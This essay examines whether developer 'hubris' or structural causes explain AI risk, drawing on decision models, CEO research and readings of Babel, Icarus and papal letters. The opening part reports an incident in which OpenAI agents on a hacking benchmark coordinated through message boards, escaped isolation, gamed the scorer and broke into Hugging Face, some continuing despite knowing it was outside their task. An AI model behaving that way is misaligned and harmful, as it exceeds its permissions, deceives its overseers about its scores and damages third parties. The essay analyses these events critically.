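In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Agents that the company had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

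Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

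Most of the trouble came from tasks that the models could not do. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The ten-check example would lead us to expect this when neither honest work nor stopping scores any points.

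The scoring also had a gap. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, but OpenAI's scorer checked only whether they had the right flag. Within hours, agents on the board had found a shortcut to flags that the scorer would have accepted. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for a way to make the shortcut appear legitimate, and according to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

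Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% gave understanding the scorer as their main reason, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) similarly describes the break-in as an effort to cover up cheating.

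A "reason" here is something a model wrote in its reasoning as it worked. One of the two AI models whose agents had taken part in the attack sorted these reasons into categories, and the investigators did not have time to check its sorting carefully. OpenAI's post instead calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because 97 of the 100 agents showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

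### Pride, competition or training

Someone who blames hubris would begin with the warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using a message board, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests within days. Overconfidence could explain this behaviour, but so could poor communication, since OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand what the messages meant.

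A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, blames this incident and earlier ones on the company's short-sightedness. But it also mentions that Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went online to find information it was not supposed to have. Axios reports that Anthropic, too, found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests. Two companies with different leaders had the same kind of problem, so the character of one company's leaders is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

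The comparison does not rule out competition as a cause, because both companies face it. Competition might explain why a company resumes tests quickly or trains on more tasks than it can inspect. There is little evidence for this in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate commercial pressure, and OpenAI says it switches off safeguards for safety reasons, because it needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect the public from it.

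Training offers an explanation for why the agents paid so much attention to the scorer, which neither pride nor competition among humans explains. A model rewarded for satisfying scorers may have learned to work out what will satisfy a scorer, even when this has little to do with the task. OpenAI used AI monitors to review the models' written reasoning from earlier training and found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

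That is a correlation in OpenAI's own data, and the company says only that it may have contributed. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, partly to learn whether the misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs. Willison (2026) suspected on his blog that the key to the incident was that it had happened while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's later report partly supports this. The first message board appeared during training, in May, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during tests.

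Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as a pursuit of high scores. Several risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI attributed the message boards to teamwork that had generalised too far, and that explains this behaviour better than reward hacking does. A few agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. Many others recognised that it was outside their task but carried on. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", which is much the same defence that AI developers racing each other give.

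Training also does not explain why the agents got as far as they did. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The company had not been running its monitoring system on these tests, and says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

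### Whether to call it an accident

Those were human decisions, and they give defenders of the hubris story their best objection. They can say that a humble developer would not have run a system it did not understand, and that doing so is overreach whatever the system then does. OpenAI could also foresee that its agents would cheat, even if it could not foresee where, because it calls reward hacking a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively.

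The AI researcher David Krueger makes a general version of this argument. In a discussion below his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He thinks that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and good intentions do not excuse them. But he also thinks that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He therefore accepts something close to the second premise of the argument against hubris stories, that the danger comes from sources other than pride, but he does not think this reduces anyone's blame.

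Several people replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. He wanted a word for cases in which an AI does something its designers never wanted, however careless they were, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger must come from someone deliberately using AI to do harm. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation is at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

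Much of this dispute is about the connotations of a word, and the legal terms are more exact. Roughly, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. When an agent left the first note on 12 May, OpenAI had little reason to expect an attack on another company. By 27 June its staff had traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board. It is much easier to argue that OpenAI was negligent in letting the test continue after that, and the argument does not require showing that anyone was proud.

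The distinction matters because ignorance and arrogance call for different remedies. When one commenter on Krueger's post proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger answered that researchers would notice nothing reckless in their own thinking and conclude that there was little to worry about. The word would also draw attention to the psychology of developers and away from the properties of the AI. A developer that does not know what its model has learned needs better tests and monitoring, which becoming humbler will not provide. An arrogant developer might have all the test results it needs and ignore them, in which case somebody else needs the power to stop it.

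OpenAI's plans since the incident include remedies of both kinds. It is adding scoring that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training that teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. If these methods work, they will work regardless of who runs the company. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most serious alerts, staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule limits the damage an overconfident person can do, even if that person becomes no humbler. However, the company that wrote the rule can relax it.

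A developer's choices still affect how often it misspecifies an objective. A more cautious company than OpenAI, or one with no rivals to keep up with, could train on fewer tasks and inspect each one, though it would probably still misspecify some objectives.

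## The case that overconfidence is a real cause

Executives at several frontier developers have said that advanced AI could kill everyone. The race models explain why they carry on if they expect a rival to build it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, accept only part of this explanation, which they call "somewhat overdoing things" in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the book's online supplement.

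A researcher at OpenAI may believe that the company, or else Google, will destroy the world whether or not she works there. If she takes the job, she at least gets a very large salary and perhaps a share of the winner's power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of reasoning plays a part, and they quote Musk's stated reason for joining the race as an example, but they doubt it is the main motive at most companies.

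### Optimism and habit

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their own explanation with optimism. People who found companies tend to overestimate their chances, because those who judge the odds soberly are less likely to try. Founders are also prone to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. As an example, they imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of serious trouble at 20 per cent. He has no experience to base that figure on, however modest it sounds, and engineers are writing to him about specific problems with the retaining walls.

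Habit is also part of the explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have discussed high odds of catastrophe for so long that the numbers no longer alarm them. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, so the risk he describes is at least 10,000 times what they accept.

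They compare this with anaesthesia. In the 1950s it killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades despite extensive study. In the 1980s anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut the death rate about a hundredfold. One explanation for the earlier lack of progress is that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that looked good compared with the rest of medicine. This explanation does not depend on a race or on pride.

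Habit can also hide how risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, a developer could keep to its limit every time and humanity would still be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

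Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI has "especially reckless people at the helm". They see ordinary people facing unusual stakes. Yet they also say that people who really understood the danger did not start AI companies, and that those who started them had found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. These claims can both be true if the founders of AI companies are no more reckless than other founders, but far more optimistic about AI than most people who have heard the same arguments.

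Much of the evidence for this account is anecdotal. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these inventors because they came to harm, so the examples do not show how often enthusiasm leads to harm. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they are guessing about what AI executives privately believe. Amodei's estimate is difficult to use as evidence of optimism. It is too low if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but somebody who thinks the risk is 1 per cent would call him a pessimist.

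### Four motives

Häggström, a mathematician, argues that AI executives must know about the danger, since they have talked about it so often. He suggests four motives that could work together. Executives may think that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, or that humanity will be better off if their own company builds it first. Their companies may have a "macho" culture in which everyone is sure of solving the technical problems in time. They also have short-term commercial incentives.

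The "macho" culture is the closest of these to hubris, and Häggström offers the least support for it. He says suitable quotations from executives and developers are easy to find but gives none, and he warns that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable.

He has better evidence that people founded companies because they trusted themselves more than others. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, and in most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, more competitors make disaster more likely. Self-confidence therefore helped create the competition that critics of hubris stories blame. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI researchers now often say China would otherwise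 get there first, but that OpenAI's people did not give this reason when OpenAI began.

If all four companies now believe that they are the safest, at least three of them are wrong, whatever the actual level of risk. But the history does not quite show that they believe this. Anthropic's founders could have been right that they would be more careful than OpenAI without thinking they would be more careful than everyone else. Even if they were right, they could still have made the race worse by joining it.

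Governments have taken similar gambles. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI described the model as probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, and called for further research, but released it anyway.

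### When the most optimistic actor decides

A decision can end up with someone who is overconfident about it, even if nobody in the field is unusually overconfident in general. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. A landowner called Thomas Austin introduced them in 1859, remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest.

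In one model, several actors can each carry out a project alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the project's true value. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor will wrongly judge the project worthwhile only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. Each actor therefore has about an 84% chance of avoiding this mistake, and the chance that all N actors avoid it is 0.84^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 58% with five actors and 82% with ten.

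Anyone who goes ahead with this project must have overestimated its value by at least 1, and the average overestimate will be about 1.5. The actors were all equally prone to error, and the one who went ahead happened to make a large overestimate. Someone who looked only at that actor would see a badly overconfident person and might blame hubris. On the next project it might be somebody else, unless the error came from a lasting trait.

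The replacement test gives a mixed result here. If a regulator could identify and stop the most optimistic of the ten actors, the risk would fall from 82% to 49%, which is the chance that at least one of the other nine judged the project worthwhile. The most optimistic actor's error therefore matters a good deal, but about half the time someone else would take their place.

Bostrom and colleagues adapted this idea from the "winner's curse" in auctions. When bidders estimate an item's value independently, the winner has usually overestimated it, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of bidders. Competition can select AI developers in a similar way. If any company that can raise the money is free to enter, the entrants will tend to be those with the highest estimates of their chances, even if they are no prouder than those that stayed out.

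These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), acknowledges that people's information is likely to overlap in practice. AI developers, for example, read much of the same research. The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead with the project worth −1 under different assumptions about the errors.

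| Errors in the estimates | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between actors | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| Identical for all actors | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but everyone is too optimistic by 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because the actors are more likely to be right or wrong together. If their errors are identical, ten actors are no more dangerous than one. But a shared tendency to optimism raises every estimate and makes even a single actor more dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a bias as a separate problem from the curse. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the culture of AI research, developers may have both problems.

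The model also assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. This fits AI less well, because many AI developers believe that it matters a great deal who builds the technology first. Such a developer might be realistic about AI but too pessimistic about its rivals. The physicist Joseph Rotblat made this kind of error. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

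The remedy for the unilateralist's curse resembles advice to be humble. An actor who is about to go ahead alone should consider that the others have probably reached less favourable estimates, and should require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher for a case in which the true values of projects are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are four actors, each should act only on an estimate above 1. This rule cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with a project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time. Advising AI developers to be humble may therefore be useful even if they are no prouder than anyone else.

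*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history does not support this caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access presumably disapproved. But they argue that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. The historical record also cannot include a gamble that ended the human race, because no one would have survived to record it.

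### What chief executives do with their own money

The model shows how overconfidence could matter without any unusual people. Testing whether differences between leaders also matter requires comparing leaders, and much of that research concerns takeovers. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) proposed that companies overpay for others because the executives who bid trust their own valuations over the market's. In *Bidder Hubris and Founder Targets*, Nagarajan, Schlingemann and colleagues (2012) note that researchers often cite overconfidence and the winner's curse to explain why buyers' shares fall when they announce a bid. But a fall in the share price shows only that investors disliked the deal, and executives can make bad deals for reasons other than overconfidence.

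Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick tried to measure hubris separately in a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions. Buyers paid higher premiums when their company had recently done well, when the press had praised the chief executive, and when the chief executive scored highly on a measure of self-importance. They measured praise by counting favourable articles in the business press, according to *Toads and Acquisitions* (2008), a blog post about the study. But good results and good press may also reflect real ability, which could justify paying more. The link between their measures and the premium was stronger where the board was weaker, because it contained many of the company's own managers or because the chief executive also chaired it. This suggests that a structural remedy, an independent board, could limit the harm from a personal failing.

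Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, measured overconfidence more directly, by looking at what chief executives did with their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Executives cannot sell these options, and their salaries and careers already depend on the same company. A cautious executive will therefore use the options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they had at least once kept an option into its final year when the shares were already worth at least 40% more than the option price.

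The study covered 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies led by overconfident executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of company-years (108 of 662), compared with 11% (343 of 3,249) for other companies, so their odds of making one in a given year were 65% higher. Investors also liked the overconfident executives' deals less. Their companies' shares lost an average of 0.9% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other buyers, after allowing for movements in the wider market.

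Some evidence comes close to the replacement test. Keith Crane ran Colgate-Palmolive for the first four years of the study, never kept an option into its final year and bought no companies. His successor, Reuben Mark, kept some of his options that long and made four acquisitions in eleven years. When Malmendier and Tate compared executives only with others who had led the same company, the overconfident ones were still more likely to make acquisitions. The test is imperfect because a board that wants to expand may choose a bold chief executive.

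Executives might also keep their options because they know something good about the company that investors do not. Malmendier and Tate reply that these executives generally earned less by waiting than they would have by selling and diversifying. A taste for risk would not easily explain why they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they classified executives by whether newspapers called them "confident" and "optimistic" or used words such as "cautious" and "frugal". The theory most clearly predicts extra acquisitions at companies with plenty of cash. Overconfidence roughly doubled the odds of an acquisition there and raised them by 55% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant.

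Later research complicates the case. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2010) examines overconfidence in the chief executive of the company being bought, which may also help explain a high price. *The dark and bright sides of hubris*, a critical review of management research on hubris, finds that researchers use the word for different things and measure them in different ways.

Overconfidence would account for about 8% of the years with an acquisition in Malmendier and Tate's data, if it explains the whole difference between the executives they called overconfident and the others. If the overconfident executives had made acquisitions at the same rate as the others, the number of those years would have fallen from 451 to about 413. The proportion could be much larger in AI if most of its leaders are overconfident, but Malmendier and Tate studied large, established companies in the 1980s and 1990s, not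 frontier AI developers.

### Overconfidence, ambition and contempt for limits

The word "hubris" can cover several faults, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. *The Origin of Failure* (2017) gives a common definition of managerial hubris as overconfidence mixed with excessive pride. Keeping an option too long is evidence only of overconfidence, a mistake about one's own abilities or prospects that a modest and considerate executive could also make.

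Ambition is a desire, for instance for power or fame, and a person can have it without being mistaken about anything. Critics of takeovers have long accused executives of building empires for their own benefit. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* contrasts this accusation with the view of Malmendier and Tate, who give executives the benefit of the doubt. An empire-builder who knows that a deal will harm shareholders has good reason to sell his own shares, whereas an overconfident executive keeps his money in the company. The main evidence for overconfidence in this research is therefore also evidence against selfish ambition. The imagined researcher at OpenAI is ambitious without being overconfident, because she expects disaster and takes the job for the money and status.

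Someone with contempt for limits may also see the danger clearly, but does not accept that it is a reason to stop or that others have a right to object. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone. Sutton is not ignoring the danger in that remark. He also turns the charge of hubris around, calling it rather arrogant to think that humans should last for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares think such views are less common among AI leaders than a readiness to shrug at a disaster they would not want.

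Häggström illustrates the question of other people's rights with a taxi driver at a bridge that has started to open. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström writes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. This complaint would stand even if Altman had estimated the risk perfectly, and it is closer to Cairns's wider account of hybris than to overconfidence.

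Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these faults a developer has. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent and keeps building AI may be underestimating the danger, or it may have decided that the potential gains are worth the risk to everyone else.

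## The case that the myths already describe collective failure

Critics of hubris stories start from the premise that these stories trace the danger to the pride of individual creators. People who argue over whether AI leaders are overconfident, ambitious or contemptuous of limits usually agree that such stories are about the faults of particular people. But some readers find groups, rulers and institutions at fault in the stories of Babel and Icarus, and the critics' first premise does not apply when the myths are used this way.

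### Nobody in particular built the tower

Babel is the best case for this view. The builders in Genesis 11 speak only as "we", and they build because they want a name and are afraid of being scattered over the earth. Wanting a name may be vanity, but the fear of being scattered is about the group. The work would have gone on much the same without any one of them, so by the replacement test no individual's character explains it.

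Later readers blamed the tower on one man. The previous chapter of Genesis mentions Nimrod, a mighty hunter whose kingdom began at Babel, but does not connect him with the tower. The first-century AD Jewish historian Josephus put him in charge of building it. In his account, Nimrod stirs up the people's contempt for God, becomes a tyrant and promises a tower too high for another flood to reach. In Pieter Bruegel the Elder's 1563 painting of the tower, masons kneel before a visiting king, whom art historians usually take to be Nimrod.

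Scholars also disagree about whether the builders were proud. In the traditional reading, a tower with its top in the heavens is an assault on God's domain, which he punishes by scattering the builders. The biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert rejected this in *The Tower of Babel and the Origin of the World's Cultures* (2007), arguing that the story explains why people have different languages and live in different places. In his reading, people try to keep one culture in one place, but God prefers many cultures. He takes "its top in the heavens" to be an ordinary expression for great height, which Deuteronomy also uses to describe city walls. Wanting a name need not be sinful either, since God promises in the next chapter to make Abraham's name great.

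The text supports him in that it contains no word for sin or pride, and God never calls the scattering a punishment. The verse that fits his reading least well is God's remark that nothing the builders plan will now be beyond them, which sounds like alarm at their power. But if he is right, the builders did nothing wrong, so his reading gives little help to someone who wants Babel to be a warning about collective failure.

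### The brick and the empire

Rabbis who discussed Babel found faults in the builders that have little to do with the tower's height. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) applies several of these readings to AI. One comes from *Pirkei d'Rabbi Eliezer*, a work of midrash, rabbinic commentary that often fills gaps in biblical stories. In it, the tower had grown so tall that carrying a brick to the top took a year. The builders kept going when a worker fell to his death, but sat down and wept when a brick fell, because replacing it would take another year.

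The height of the tower partly explains this. If replacing a brick takes a year and replacing a labourer takes no time, anyone responsible for the schedule will worry more about bricks, however modest he is. But the schedule cannot explain why nobody stopped to mourn the man, because the builders found time to mourn the brick. They were under pressure, but they also treated other people as if they did not count, which a Greek accuser might have called hybris. Polonetsky and Tene see the same attitude in companies that treat workers replaced by AI as costs to cut.

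A second reading concerns power. Polonetsky and Tene credit the medieval commentator Nachmanides with seeing that the builders reversed God's original blessing to spread out and fill the earth. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, in *The Dignity of Difference*, took Babel to be the Bible's first critique of empire, an attempt to impose one language and one order on everybody. This has some historical support, since the Assyrian king Sargon II boasted in an inscription of making captives who spoke different languages "of one mouth". On Sacks's reading, the scattering restores what the builders had tried to undo. Polonetsky and Tene think AI is heading towards a new Babel, with two governments and about half a dozen companies holding most of the computing power, money and talent.

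They also cite the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. The court took unanimity as a sign that its members had stopped thinking. If each of the 23 judges in a capital case independently had a 90% chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant, all 23 would do so only about 9% of the time. If a court was often unanimous, its judges were probably copying one another or shared the same prejudice. Agreement among AI developers who read the same research deserves similar suspicion.

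Another midrash describes the building site after God has confused the builders' languages. A builder asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and the builder attacks him. Polonetsky and Tene take this scene to represent people living under AI-run institutions and markets that nobody can understand. The scene also looks a little like misspecification, but the builders' misunderstanding begins only when God intervenes, whereas a developer can misspecify an objective from the first day of training.

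### Too much coordination or too little

These readings make Babel a story about a group, but the builders coordinate well. They share a language, agree on a plan and carry it out until God stops them. According to the race models, AI developers, by contrast, cannot agree to slow down because each expects the others to carry on.

The difference affects what a reader would recommend. Suppose the United States and China proposed to merge their leading AI projects into one international laboratory. Someone worried about race dynamics would have reason to welcome this, because a single project has nobody to race against. Someone who followed Sacks's reading of Babel would worry that one project was replacing several. Someone who blamed Babel on the builders' pride would ask whether the new laboratory's leaders were humbler than those of the separate projects.

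Both fears could be justified. Competition might be the main danger while several developers are closely matched, and monopoly once one of them has won. Measures to end the competition could then lead to monopoly. Scott Alexander's Gardener would end the race by taking control of everything, which is close to what Sacks objects to.

### Babel or Jerusalem

Pope Leo XIV tries to address both dangers in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial age (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

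Leo XIV warns early in the letter against pride and what he calls the "Babel syndrome". His alternative is the story of Nehemiah, who organised the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the fifth century BC. Polonetsky and Tene describe the contrast as one between a single tower under one name and a wall with many gates, where each family is responsible for its own section.

The letter deals with the circumstances in which people build AI as well as with pride. Leo discusses the concentration of power and the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's term for the habit of treating the world as something to master by technical means. He wants to "disarm" AI by freeing it from competition. He also touches on training, observing that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, because they do not design every detail.

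The story of Nehemiah helps connect them because it describes both a virtue and a way of organising work. The biblical account divides the wall into about forty sections. A wall with a gap protects nobody, so everyone depends on the least reliable builders. If each of forty families independently had a 98% chance of finishing its section, they would have only about a 45% chance of completing the whole wall. AI could be similar if one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

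Nehemiah can deal with this problem partly because he is governor and the Persian king has given him letters of authority and timber from the royal forest. When the nobles of Tekoa, a town in Judah, refuse to work, other men from Tekoa repair a second section. Even with the work divided among many families, somebody has to make sure that it all gets done, and this is the part of the story most useful for AI governance.

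Neither story shows how people who would rather be careful end up racing, because Babel's builders have no rivals and the families in Jerusalem are not competing to finish first. Leo can use the two images to criticise pride and competition together, but not to explain how one leads to the other.

### Structures of sin

An older piece of Catholic teaching, John Paul II's 1988 encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, does offer an explanation. It describes economic and social mechanisms that people direct but that work almost automatically, keeping some countries rich and others poor. John Paul II traced these mechanisms to what he called "structures of sin". The Jesuit Michael Hainz explains that these structures begin in personal sins, above all greed for profit and a desire for power at any price, and then become social or even global.

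John Paul thought that nations and blocs, like individuals, could act out of these desires. The Los Angeles Times' *Pontiff Blames Cold War for 3rd World Woes* reported that he accused both the American and Soviet blocs of imposing structures of sin on developing nations. He was writing about two superpowers whose rivalry harmed third parties, so the idea applies fairly easily to AI.

Some people, acting out of greed or a desire for power, create a market, an alliance or a weapons programme. It then rewards others for behaving the same way, and their behaviour makes it harder to dismantle. Häggström's history of AI companies could fit this pattern. The founders' distrust of one another helped create a race that would now put pressure on modest leaders too. Replacing the leaders today might change little, although different founders might never have started the race.

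Readers of *Magnifica Humanitas* can use this doctrine to connect Leo's warnings about pride and competition, whatever part it plays in the letter itself. The doctrine also challenges the fourth premise of the argument against hubris stories, that people do not deserve the main blame for what they could not have changed. In *Reconciliation and Penance* (1984), John Paul wrote that people sin personally when they could limit a social evil but use the supposed impossibility of changing the world as an excuse. An executive who says that the race leaves no choice would therefore have to show that this is true.

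Catholics can still disagree about where reform should begin. The lecture *John Paul II's Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* lists among the encyclical's main new points that the social problem is a moral one and "therefore – primarily – a personal issue". Someone who accepts this might try to reform people before institutions, while someone more impressed by how automatically the mechanisms work would start with the rules.

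The doctrine also assumes that a harmful structure is rooted in sin, which may not be true of every AI race. Two developers may race because each expects the other to be careless, even if neither is greedy or wants power for its own sake. An engineer may write a faulty scoring program without sinning, and the model will still learn from it.

### Two replies to the Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agrees with Leo that people can steer the technology and should not leave it to market incentives and strategic pressure. But he cannot make sense of the contrast between Babel and Jerusalem. He asks whether Babel's fault was too much central planning, whether the tower offended God or just did not work, and why Babel is considered dehumanising. He concludes that the metaphor does not match the story.

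The rabbinic readings answer some of these questions. Sacks's account of empire explains what was wrong with the central plan, and the story of the fallen brick shows how the work became dehumanising. But that story is not in Genesis, and Sacks's reading is one among several. A reader who knows only the nine verses could reasonably be as puzzled as Mowshowitz.

His more serious complaint is that Leo treats AI as a tool and does not consider what will happen if it becomes much more intelligent than people. The choice of stories may add to this problem. Bricks stay where people put them, so neither Babel nor Jerusalem can show what it is like to make something that acts in ways nobody intended. The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice and his unstoppable broom shows this better.

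The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to Leo's metaphor for almost the opposite reason. In *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel*, it dismisses the question of whether AI represents "hubris or moral failure" and asks whether societies use AI well. It compares AI to a hammer, which can build a house or serve as a weapon. ITIF expects people to adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet, and worries more about slow adoption than about haste.

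ITIF therefore rejects the hubris story without accepting the structural one. It counts competition among the things that keep AI companies accountable, along with the law and their customers. Competition may hold companies accountable for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's bad answers, because customers can switch to another company. It is much less likely to do so for a disaster that also harms people who never bought the product, since a company that saved money on safety could gain customers until the disaster happened.

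The hammer is also a poor comparison for the models in the Hugging Face incident. They may have had no independent moral agency, as ITIF says of technologies, but they broke into Hugging Face without any human directing them, and a hammer does nothing unless someone uses it.

### Icarus and the governments

Bertrand Russell used the Icarus story to describe a collective danger in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924), even though a story about a boy who ignores his father seems less promising than Babel for this kind of defence. He was answering the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had given a hopeful lecture about science the year before and named it after Daedalus. Russell replied that his experience of statesmen and governments made him doubt that science would make people happier. He expected dominant groups to use it to increase their power, and he feared that Icarus's fate might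 befall "the populations whom modern men of science have taught to fly".

Russell thought that science had made communities more powerful without making them kinder or better at controlling themselves. He believed that the strongest passions groups share are hatred and rivalry towards other groups, and that science lets them act on these passions more effectively. He thought a world government might end the rivalry, but that it would probably come about through the domination of one group, such as the United States. He was not sure that this would be better than the collapse of civilisation. Readers of Babel who fear both a race and an empire face the same dilemma.

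Russell also imagined something close to the replacement test, in which a secret society of physiologists kidnaps all the world's rulers on the same day and injects them with a substance that makes them benevolent. He believed this would transform politics. But he thought physiologists who were not already benevolent would not want to do it, and could win money and titles by making soldiers more ferocious instead. His Icarus is therefore collective, but character still matters, because he expects the danger to decrease if every ruler changes at once.

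The story can also be read through Daedalus, an engineer who works for rulers. In the Cretan legends he builds a wooden cow so that Queen Pasiphaë can mate with a bull, and then a labyrinth where King Minos can hide her child, the Minotaur. Any craftsman trapped on Crete by Minos would have had reason to think of flying, and a critic of hubris stories could blame the dangerous flight on the king, who closed the safer routes.

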